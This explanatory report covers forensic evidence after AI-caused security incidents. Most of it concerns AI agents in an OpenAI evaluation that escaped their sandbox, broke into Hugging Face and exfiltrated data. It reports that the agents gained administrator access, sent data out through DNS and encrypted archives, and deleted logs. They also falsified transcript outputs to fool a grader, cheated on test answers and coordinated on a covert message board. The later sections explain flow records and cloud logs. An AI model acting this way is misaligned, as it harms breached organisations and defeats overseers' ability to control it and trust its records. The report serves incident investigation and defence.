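# Tamper-Resistant Records of Data Flows After an AI-Caused Security Incident

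## What is an AI-caused security incident, and what records does it leave?

An AI-caused security incident occurs when an AI agent's own actions breach a computer system or leak data from it, whether or not the organisation running the agent intended it. After a breach, customers, regulators and lawmakers first ask the affected organisation much the same questions: what data left, when, how much, and who has it now. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test. Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to ask for a "detailed, time-stamped timeline" from the model's first unauthorised or anomalous action through detection, containment and repair.

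A timeline like that is only as reliable as the records behind it. An agent that has broken into a machine may have been able to edit or delete the records on it. Investigators therefore look for tamper-resistant records, which are hard to alter or delete. They look in particular for records of network traffic that are made by a separate device and stored on a separate system, out of the agent's reach. These traffic records can show that data moved, but often cannot show what the data was.

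An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools over many steps with little or no human direction. Its operator is the organisation that runs it, which may not be the company that trained the model. The environment is the set of machines, accounts and networks that the operator intends the agent to stay within. Engineers call it a sandbox when the operator isolates it from everything else. Egress is any traffic that leaves an environment, including harmless traffic such as a request for a software package. Whether traffic counts as egress depends on whose boundary it crosses. For example, a stolen file is egress from the victim's network but incoming traffic on the network where the agent runs.

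### The Hugging Face intrusion

The main case is the intrusion of July 2026 into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in a technical report that August. It was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for downloading software packages, and from 8 July they exploited a flaw in it to reach the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material useful for their tasks. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to compromise parts of its production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July and run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets.

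Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and did not know which model had driven it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual identity-related activity around the package service, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

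The connection emerged on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

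Details of what data had left emerged gradually. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had touched customer data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were taking, and that the only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. OpenAI's list is longer because it also covers Hugging Face's own property, including four private code repositories.

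It also shows why it is harder than it sounds to work out how much data was taken and who has it. On 12 July an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file to a sandbox hosted by Modal, a cloud company. A few hours later an agent downloaded the same file to OpenAI's environment. The downloads total about 1.46 GB, but they are two copies of one file, held in two places. Another agent encrypted a 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. Anyone could have downloaded the parts, but not read them without the key.

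The start date also depends on the question being asked. The production compromise began on 11 July, but OpenAI's chronology starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the package service.

Similar incidents came to light within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, says in its *Incident Report* that agents it was testing in July 2026 took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, targeting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to escape a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found break-ins by its models at three organisations. Meta said its model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, according to a statement quoted in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model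 hacked another company during testing*.

### The records an incident leaves

OpenAI's decisive alert came from identity-related activity and AISI's came from data leaving over the network, while Anthropic found its cases by reading transcripts. These three kinds of record have different authors, and an agent's chance of interfering differs with each.

| Record | Who writes it | What it helps to establish | Could an agent that controls its machine change it? |
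|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: the running record of an agent's reasoning, commands and the outputs returned to it | The operator's software that runs the agent | What the agent did, in what order and for what stated reason | In part. It may be unable to edit the stored copy and still be able to falsify outputs that go into it |
| Logs on the machine | The operating system and the programs running on it | Commands, logins, files opened | Yes |
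| Service and identity logs | Package servers, cloud platforms, login systems | Which account did what, and when | Not from its own machine alone; possibly, if it becomes an administrator of the service |
| Flow records | A recorder, meaning a device or service that observes traffic, such as a router or firewall | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much | Not if both the recorder and the store of finished records are out of reach |
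| Full packet captures | A device that copies the traffic itself | The content, where nobody has encrypted it | As for flow records |
| Records held by other organisations | Victims, hosting companies, public platforms | What happened at the far end | Not unless it has gained control there too |

Only the transcript offers evidence of why an agent did something. Anthropic could tell from one model's written reasoning that in all four runs against the same company, the model eventually recognised the target as real and carried on. AISI's staff went to the transcripts as soon as the network alert came in, and later counted the 19 actions by combining automated scanning with expert reading. But the operator keeps the transcripts, and Hugging Face had none of OpenAI's when it wrote its disclosure. Transcripts can also be unreliable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation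 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct on OpenAI's premises. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, estimates that agents had spoofed parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, all on a small scale.

Logs on a machine can be very detailed. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts the company's fuller account, in which investigators used the agent's logs on a code sandbox to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Such logs also deserve the most suspicion, because anyone with root (full administrative control) on a machine can rewrite its logs or stop it from keeping any. OpenAI reports that agents had root in at least one of the hosted sandboxes they used. The 17,600 figure includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Its analysts also had to separate genuine impact from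 decoy activity in the log, so even an intact record of commands needed interpreting to establish what data had left.

Service and identity logs are kept outside the agent's own machine. When an agent requests a file from a cloud platform or a new access token from a package server, the platform or server records the request, and control of the agent's machine gives no power over that entry. In OpenAI's case, however, agents made themselves administrators of the package service, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July agents also read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Having a sensor's credentials does not necessarily allow anyone to alter what the sensor has already sent elsewhere, but investigators must check whether it does.

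Another, more ordinary weakness of identity logs is that they identify accounts, which several agents can share. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for the package service, so an entry under that credential could not by itself show which agent had acted.

A flow record gives the two endpoints of a network exchange, its start and end times, and the number of bytes sent each way. Of the records that directly show when data moved and how much, it takes the fewest resources to collect, and it can be made on a device where the agent has no account. AISI's case shows the kind of signal network records can provide. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network that passes traffic through a chain of relays so that it appears to come from elsewhere. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within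 minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. However, the alert came from general security monitoring that caught the activity after the fact, and the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July.

When traffic passes through a relay, flow records may not show its final recipient. With Tor, a recorder at AISI's boundary would log the first relay but not the final destination. The package service at OpenAI had a similar effect inside the network. A recorder next to the sandbox would have logged agents exchanging data with an approved internal server, while one at the network's outer edge would have logged that server contacting the internet. Neither record alone links an agent to an outside address. Someone has to match the two by time and size, or find the request in the server's own log.

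A full packet capture stores the traffic itself, and in principle it is the only network record that can show exactly what data left. Capturing the 731 MB download would take at least 731 MB of storage, while the flow record for a single connection takes well under a kilobyte, so few organisations capture everything for long. Captures also lose much of their value because most web traffic is encrypted in transit. The agent that moved the 16 MB archive had also encrypted the file before uploading it. A capture of that upload would have preserved five unreadable pieces with their sizes and times, and a flow record would largely have given those sizes and times anyway.

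Other organisations may also hold records of the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI's alert was linked to Hugging Face's intrusion by matching the two companies' separate findings, which neither company could have done alone. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these incidents, quotes a later example from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation searched its systems for traces of OpenAI's agents and found edits to its wikis, failed attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits appear to have started on 12 May, and Willison posted the findings in October. Wikis keep their edit histories indefinitely, but an organisation that deletes its network logs after 90 days would have had none left from May to search.

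Outside records are also of little use until somebody checks them. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. The company had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic conceded that it and its testing partner could have reviewed their own network logs more thoroughly.

Records held by an outside organisation can also be altered. When people on the code-hosting platform GitHub challenged a malicious contribution from one of the agents in AISI's tests, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An account holder can edit the visible page but not the platform's internal logs. Hugging Face is a harder case because the outside organisation with the relevant records was also the one under attack, and the agents had root access to at least one of its production machines.

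## Could investigators trust the agents' own records in the Hugging Face case?

Investigators could trust most of what the agents' records showed about their conduct, but could not determine from those records alone what data had left. Some agents learned to falsify parts of their transcripts and did so during the intrusion, though the outside researchers who discovered this saw only small tests of it. Most of the transcripts those researchers examined had gaps, and none gave times for individual actions. Their copy of the agents' messages was made after agents had gained the ability to edit the messages. Hugging Face had no transcripts and worked from a log it had recovered from a machine the agents controlled.

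### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but from 8 July agents used its package service as an improvised message board to share files, credentials and plans. Wijk and colleagues studied this board alongside the transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August.

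By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They also had 1.2 million entries from the board, mostly fragments of files, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

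### How complete were the transcripts?

OpenAI selected the first transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six, then ran a larger test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. The selected transcripts had missed most of the attack, and the researchers could discover this because the board was a separate record.

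For the third visit, OpenAI chose transcripts by a simpler rule. It supplied 1,196 that mentioned the board, all from 7–13 July test runs by the two models involved. The researchers repeated their attribution check with 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, identified a likely author for six more, and could not attribute the remaining one. They concluded that agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it.

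Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. One cause was that an agent's working environment sometimes reset to an earlier state, erasing the recent part of its transcript and memory. Two of the 100 messages came from a stretch lost this way. They were still on the board, but the transcript had no record of the agent writing them, and the agent later reasoned about seeing messages it did not remember sending. By a separate estimate, resets removed 3–4% of the agents' activity. Other transcripts seem to stop too early. In one case, a message appeared on the board two hours after its likely author's transcript ended.

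A loss of under 10% hardly matters for describing how hundreds of agents behaved. It matters more for investigating a leak, because a single missing command could have downloaded a file.

The test also cannot detect an agent that never posted on the board, or a message that someone deleted before OpenAI copied the board, because it starts from messages in that copy. Agents also passed files to each other through Hugging Face datasets and an outside storage service. The researchers had only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package service with a fresh installation, which erased an earlier board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old installation's storage, so a copy of the earlier board's messages may survive, but METR and Redwood did not examine it.

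### What did the agents falsify?

Agents partly falsified 7% of the transcripts, or at least 96. Each of these shows a command or an output that does not match what the machine did. In one test, the output should have been "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small experiment and was obvious once they looked at it. They found no transcript in which an agent had falsified a large number of entries to achieve a further goal.

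The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search that produced it missed falsification by the agent that had founded the board. The researchers learned only on their third visit that any falsification had succeeded, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would not have mentioned the problem.

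The researchers cannot rule out subtler falsification that nobody noticed, since good falsification would be hard to detect. They think it unlikely because they saw only crude tests, and they would expect some attempts between those and tampering that leaves no trace. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on an absence of evidence and covers only the period up to 13 July. Agents broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure over the following six days, which could have given them new ways to tamper with records.

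The agents' motive for tampering suggests that false entries are more common around test answers than around the data taken from Hugging Face. Many agents had worked out the answers to their test tasks in a way the rules did not allow, and they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50%. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents reasoned only about fooling the grader, not people. However, an agent that wanted to hide a theft could use the same ability to do so.

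The falsified transcripts also contained clues to the falsification. Agents had to prepare for it, and their preparation appeared in the transcripts. A search found no attempts by the agents to disguise their reasoning. In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the agent's next thoughts express delight that the trick worked.

Many agents edited or deleted log files on their own machines, and several correctly recognised in their reasoning that a grader would probably use another copy. OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a different mechanism, so edits on the agents' machines did not affect them. This protection is the basic reason for keeping records out of agents' reach. The researchers found no successful edit to a past entry in the transcripts they had.

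### How reliable are the times?

The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it could not reconstruct times for individual actions with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them. Agents occasionally saw the real time, for example when they asked their machine for the date or when a web server's reply included it. The researchers treated these readings as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. If an agent took ten steps between a reading at 12:00 and another at 12:10, they would place the fifth at 12:05.

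To test the method, the researchers hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. This test favours stretches with many clock readings, so the researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten that were fixed points proved accurate to within seconds, and the ten that were estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. An estimate could still be wrong by hours where readings are sparse, or near the beginning or end of a run.

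One weakness is that most of the clock readings are outputs returned to an agent, and agents had learned to falsify outputs. The researchers discarded readings that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times, and they report no case of an agent faking the time.

Their times can also be set beside the chronology that OpenAI published:

| Event (all times UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
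|---|---|---|
| Start of the main message board, 8 July | about 23:00 | 16:01 |
| An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses its own internal data, 11 July | about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face production machine, 11 July | about 16:00 | 16:07 |

The last three agree to within minutes, but the researchers relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details, so the agreement may not be fully independent. The times for the board differ by seven hours, probably because the sources define its start differently. The researchers date it from the first real message, but they say its founder had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create entries there. OpenAI's time fits those first trial entries.

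Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. Neither report explains the difference, which matters because the number determines how many account holders someone has to warn.

### Could agents have changed their messages?

The board had been useful for finding gaps in the transcripts, but agents had more control over it than over the transcripts. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator permissions on the system that ran it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues found some unsuccessful attempts to do this in their transcripts, but they had no transcripts from the break-in on 19 July. They judge it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that matters, partly because agents had little reason to, but they cannot rule it out.

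The names on the messages were also unreliable evidence of authorship, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. A valid signature shows that the signer holds the secret key used to sign earlier messages, but not which agent the signer is. At least 19 agents published keys, and by the end of the day they had signed 429 of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board, excluding files. For unsigned messages, the safest way to identify the author is to find the point in a transcript where an agent wrote the message, as the researchers did for 93 of the 100 messages they sampled.

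### Does OpenAI's statement contradict the finding?

One sentence in OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, appears to contradict the finding about falsified entries. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." Yet the transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues contained false outputs.

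Both statements can be true if "affected" means that something already in the log was changed or deleted. On that reading, the log accurately recorded the false information the agent received. This is consistent with the researchers finding no successful edit to a past entry.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's graders and monitors use logs other than the transcripts it shared. The researchers guess that a grading model would have used the same kind of transcript they had, which would count against this explanation. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no grader that read transcripts, so the agents' attempt to deceive one by falsifying records could not have affected grading.

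If OpenAI meant that no false output ever reached a log its monitors read, and its monitors read these transcripts, then one of the two reports is wrong. Neither gives enough detail to settle this. OpenAI probably knew about the 96 transcripts, because it commented on drafts of the METR report and drew on the investigation for its own. The two claims also cover different material. OpenAI described the attempts it had observed in a review of past training and evaluation runs, while the researchers described about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week.

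The first reading seems the most likely, which means an intact log can still be wrong about what a machine did. Protecting a transcript against later editing does not solve this, because the output is already false when the transcript records it. An investigator who needs to know whether a command sent a file somewhere has to look for a record made by something other than the agent's machine.

### What did Hugging Face recover?

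Hugging Face had to rely on the agents' own records from the start. Its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), appeared on 27 July, a month before the reports from OpenAI and METR. The account's main source was the hijacked sandbox at Modal from which the agents ran the attack. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs the agents had left there while it was working to stop the intrusion.

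According to the summary quoted by Schneier, analysts translated the log entries into shell commands and submissions to the evaluation service that ran in the sandbox. They then matched these with Hugging Face's own records, particularly those from its dataset-processing machines and its API (the interface programs use to access the platform). The agents had encrypted many of the instructions and files they sent, and the analysts deciphered most of these with the help of an AI model. They sorted the roughly 17,600 recovered actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, into about 6,280 groups. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated version published alongside, gives the exact total as 17,613.

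The agents could have rewritten the sandbox log, but an entry in it is much stronger evidence if it matches one in Hugging Face's own logs. The sandbox had no direct network path into Hugging Face's cluster, and the agents got results out through the company's API and through datasets on its public platform, so Hugging Face was well placed to record the traffic itself. To fake a match, an agent would have had to falsify the sandbox log and alter a corresponding record at Hugging Face. Logs kept on any production machine where the agents had root deserve less weight than logs kept elsewhere.

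Matching is less useful for finding missing records, because the recovered actions came from one sandbox and agents also reached Hugging Face by other routes. For instance, the second download of the 731 MB file went through OpenAI's package service, and the sandbox log would not necessarily show it. Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents accessed no customer content beyond five datasets therefore depends mainly on how complete its own platform logs are.

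OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran in the Modal sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first action Hugging Face recovered. The two accounts can both be right, because Hugging Face also counted submissions to the evaluation service, and agents may have been sending those before one of them succeeded in running code.

OpenAI's transcripts later added information that the sandbox log could not show. The summary that Schneier quotes describes the intruder as a single agent, while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Hugging Face also inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. The researchers had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. It labeled 97 as interested in how the test was scored and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other attempts. About 60% seemed to care most about the scoring. The researchers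 did not check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, Hugging Face had identified a real motive but not the main one, and an investigator looking only for stolen solutions might have paid too little attention to source code.

### How independent were the checks?

Other people have tried to reconstruct the incident without access to either company. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, used the trail agents left in public and released a redacted dataset so that others could examine the evidence. It found, among other things, that agents tried to remove traces of their work, searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, and sent data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Such public evidence lets outsiders check parts of the companies' accounts and add to them.

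Asymmetric Security also worked from public data in an October 2026 study, and could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive data, because some records no longer existed and others were inaccessible. Responders sometimes have good reason to remove evidence. Soon after the 19 July alert, OpenAI began to preserve and then remove the files agents had left publicly accessible on the outside storage service. Those files included credentials, so leaving them up would have been dangerous. Once such files are gone, outsiders depend on whatever copy the company kept.

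That makes the independence of the people who do get access more important. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, has criticised the METR investigation as too narrow in scope and access, and much of Wijk and colleagues' account of their work supports him. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, which left out the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's investigation, and whether agents had used the board to attack anyone else. The researchers could not run the internal model that had done most of the work, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

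OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report except the general terms of the arrangement. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private version had more than a hundred, and withheld details such as how often environments reset. The researchers state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but say that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

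Because of the volume of material, the researchers left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The researchers' access improved considerably during the work. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI at first chose to proceed with the data they already had, saying the rest would take substantial additional time to assemble. After tests showed how much was missing, it invited them back and supplied the transcripts that brought coverage above 90%. It also let them speak in some depth with nine of its researchers and raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The evidence of falsification came from that last visit, so OpenAI's decision to widen access led to one of the least flattering findings in the report.

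Wildeford's criticism is therefore weaker against the report's account of the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, because the researchers tested the material behind it. The criticism is much stronger on the question of what data the agents took. The extent of the breach was outside the METR report's scope, so the report does not independently confirm either company's list of the data taken. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but each company chose who would check its work.

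## What does a flow record show?

A flow record shows when two addresses exchanged data and how much, so investigators can use it to check a company's list of stolen data. A large transfer that matches nothing on the list needs an explanation. The check's reliability depends on the recorder. A recorder that examines only one packet in a thousand will probably miss a small theft, and some cloud providers' logs leave out whole kinds of traffic.

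### From packets to a record

Computers send data over a network in packets, usually no larger than about 1,500 bytes. Each packet has headers, which hold addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which holds the data itself. A recorder needs only the headers to make a flow record.

The usual format for flow records grew out of NetFlow, which the equipment maker Cisco created for its routers and switches. *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9* (Claise, 2004) describes the version from which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, developed the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) standard. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as the packets that pass one point in a network during some period and share certain properties, which are the flow's key. The traditional key has five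 parts: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the protocol. A port is a number that separates one conversation from another on the same machine. The protocol, usually TCP or UDP, is the set of rules by which the two machines exchange packets.

Sadasivan (2009), in *Architecture for IP Flow Information Export*, sets out the stages of the process. In a typical recorder they work like this:

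1. The recorder reads a packet's headers and notes the time.
2. It drops the packet from measurement if the administrator has told it to sample or filter and the packet is not selected. The packet itself still travels on.
3. It looks for the packet's key in a table of open flows. If the key is new, it adds an entry and enters the packet's time as the start.
4. It adds one to the entry's packet count, adds the packet's length to the byte count, and updates the time of the last packet.
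5. When the flow ends or a timer runs out, it closes the entry and sends the finished record to a store.

A recorder uses two timers to close flow records. The idle timeout closes a record when no packet has arrived for a set time. The active timeout closes it after a set time even if packets are still arriving, so that a long transfer is reported before it finishes. A recorder can also close a record when a TCP packet marks the end of the connection, or when it runs short of memory. UDP has no closing packet, so the recorder depends on the timers for UDP traffic, which includes a growing share of web traffic.

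### Reading one record

The following is an invented flow record that a recorder at the edge of an environment might produce while a machine inside uploads a file.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 10.0.4.17 | A machine inside the environment |
| Destination address | 203.0.113.50 | A server outside it |
| Source port | 51544 | A temporary number that the sending machine chose for this connection |
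| Destination port | 443 | The usual port for encrypted web traffic |
| Protocol | 6 | TCP |
| First packet | 14:03:00.004 UTC | The first packet counted in this record |
| Last packet | 14:03:59.998 UTC | The last packet counted in this record |
| Packets | 8,400 | Packets sent from source to destination |
| Bytes | 12,600,000 | Total length of those packets |
| End reason | 2 | The active timeout closed the record |

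In one minute, the machine sent about 12.6 MB to the outside server, and it had probably not finished. The average packet was 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum, which suggests a bulk transfer rather than someone browsing. Port 443 suggests encrypted web traffic but does not prove it, because any program can use that port.

*IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Entities* (2007), a register that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority still updates, gives the official definitions of these fields. The usual byte counter includes packet headers as well as payload, so its total is slightly higher than the amount of data sent. If headers took 52 bytes of each packet, the 8,400 packets could have carried at most 12.16 MB. Resent packets are also counted twice if they pass the recorder twice.

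The record covers only one direction. The server's replies form another flow, with the addresses and ports swapped, and a store can pair the two to show how much data went each way. IPFIX also has an extension that puts both directions in one record. When an agent downloaded the 731 MB file from Hugging Face, nearly all the bytes would have been in the replies, so an investigator who searched only for large uploads from the agent's machine would have missed the download.

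IPFIX records can be hard to interpret years later for two reasons. Each record contains only a series of values, and a separate message, the template, gives their order and meaning. An organisation that archives the values without the template may be unable to read them. IPFIX also allows a recorder to disguise values for privacy, for example by shortening addresses, adding random noise to counters or shifting all timestamps by the same amount. IANA lists codes for declaring this, but the default code does not specify whether a field was altered. Investigators therefore need the recorder's settings as well as its output.

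### How do timeouts affect the timing?

Suppose the upload ran from 14:00 to 14:10 at a steady rate, and the recorder had a 60-second active timeout. The recorder would produce about ten records of 12.6 MB each, totalling 126 MB. The record above would be the fourth.

Splitting the upload into ten records shows how much data left in each minute. A single record for the whole connection would show only that 126 MB left between 14:00 and 14:10. If a responder revoked the agent's credentials at 14:06:30, the ten records would show that 75.6 MB had left by 14:06 and 88.2 MB by 14:07. They would not show how much left in the 30 seconds before the revocation, because a record gives no times for the packets between its first and last. Interpolation would give a total of 81.9 MB at the revocation, which is accurate only if the rate was steady.

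The disadvantage is that somebody has to put the records of a split connection back together. *Flow Expiration Criteria*, a guide from the network switch maker Extreme Networks, assigns this job to the software that collects the records. An analyst who skips this step might report one upload as ten. A pause can also split a connection into separate flows. With a 15-second idle timeout, an upload that stalled for 40 seconds would appear as two flows, although the machine never closed the connection.

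To add up the pieces correctly, an investigator also needs to know which counter the recorder used. The usual IPFIX counter gives the bytes since the previous report, so the ten values add up to the true total. Another counter gives a running total, so the ten records would read 12.6 MB, 25.2 MB and so on up to 126 MB, and adding them together would give 693 MB, which is wrong.

### Records from routers and taps

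A router can make flow records for the traffic it forwards, or an organisation can install a tap, which copies the traffic on a link to a separate machine that makes the records. A router's main job is forwarding, so administrators often have it examine only a sample of packets to reduce the load on it. A machine fed by a tap can examine every packet if it is fast enough.

A flow record describes traffic at one place. Many networks give their machines private addresses and translate these into one shared public address at the edge. A recorder on the private side of the translator captures the private addresses. One on the public side captures only the shared address, and telling the machines apart from its records requires the translator's own log. If traffic passes both recorders, adding their records together counts the same bytes twice. Sadasivan recommends that recorders send the store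 the place of observation along with their records, which lets an analyst recognise such duplicates.

Customers of a cloud provider cannot install a tap in its data centres, but some providers will copy traffic for them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls this traffic mirroring. Its *Traffic Mirroring limitations* lists some traffic that the service cannot copy, including clock synchronisation and a virtual machine's requests for information about itself.

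### Cloud flow logs

Cloud providers can also make the records. This is convenient because the provider observes the traffic outside the customer's virtual machines and the customer has no equipment to run. However, the entries differ between providers, and none of the three largest always defaults to the 60-second scheme above.

AWS's *Flow log records*, Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* and Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* describe them as follows:

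| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft (Azure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered by one entry | Up to 10 minutes by default. One minute if the customer chooses it, or always on machines built on Amazon's Nitro system | 5 seconds by default, adjustable up to 15 minutes | 5 minutes while a connection continues |
| Byte counts | One direction per entry | Estimates based on a sample of packets | Both directions in one entry, headers included |
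| A trap for investigators | Start and end times may be up to 60 seconds late | An outbound entry may describe packets that a firewall then blocked | The entry that opens a connection has no counts |

A delay of 60 seconds can matter because agents work quickly. The actions that Hugging Face recovered from the hijacked sandbox averaged nearly three a minute over more than four days, so if a recorded time is a minute late, any of several commands may have caused the transfer.

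Google Cloud samples outgoing packets before it applies firewall rules, so an entry in its flow logs shows that a machine tried to send data but not that the data left. A company that overlooks this could report a leak that never happened. Azure's flow logs give blocked flows a separate code.

In one of Microsoft's examples of an Azure flow log, a virtual machine sends 2,217 bytes to port 443 on an outside server and gets 32,466 bytes back within five and a half seconds. That looks like an ordinary web request. Flow logs hold addresses and counts but no content, so Microsoft's description of them as "the source of truth for all network activity in your cloud environment" is too strong.

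AWS is frank about what its logs omit. According to AWS's *Flow log limitations*, they leave out, among other things:

- queries that virtual machines send to Amazon's own DNS server
- requests to the service that gives a virtual machine information about itself
- clock synchronisation and the automatic assignment of addresses
- traffic on certain short-lived gateways that the customer deletes within minutes

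The DNS omission is the most serious for investigating a leak, because DNS queries can carry data, and agents in the Hugging Face case sent data out this way. On a network that uses Amazon's DNS server, the flow log would contain no sign of such a leak, so the customer needs a separate log of DNS queries. Customers who run their own DNS server get flow records of the traffic to it, but these don't show which names a machine looked up.

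Requests to the information service do not leave the environment, but that service can issue temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. Investigators need other logs to find out whether an agent obtained any. AWS also warns that it may skip some records because of internal errors or limited capacity, so the absence of a record is weaker evidence than its presence.

### What do connection, proxy and DNS logs add?

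A flow record gives an address, which often doesn't reliably show who received the data because large hosting companies serve thousands of unrelated websites from the same addresses. Three other kinds of log can narrow down the possible recipients, but they usually require more storage and intrude more on users' privacy.

Connection logs come from software that examines more of the traffic than its addresses. Zeek, a widely used open-source network monitor, reads a copy of the traffic and writes a line for each connection, with its duration and the bytes of payload sent each way. The line includes an identifier that also appears in Zeek's more detailed logs, such as those for DNS lookups and encrypted connections. The log for encrypted connections often includes the name of the server the client requested, because clients usually send that name before encryption begins, though a newer version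 of the encryption protocol can hide it. By default, Zeek writes the line only after the connection ends, so the ten-minute upload would be one line, which is easier to read than ten flow records but has no breakdown by minute.

A proxy server makes web requests on behalf of other machines. Its logs can record the account that made each request, the full web address and the size of the reply. If the traffic is encrypted, a proxy can normally log only the server's name and port unless the organisation has set it up to decrypt the traffic. Decryption exposes passwords and private messages to whoever can read the log. A proxy can identify an agent if each agent has its own account. OpenAI gave many of its workloads the same credential for the package service, so a proxy could not have used that credential to identify an agent.

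DNS logs record which machine looked up which name, when, and often what answer it received. They help match the addresses in flow records to names, and they may reveal data hidden in the names. A lookup does not prove that the machine then connected to the server, and a machine can connect without a new lookup by reusing a recent answer.

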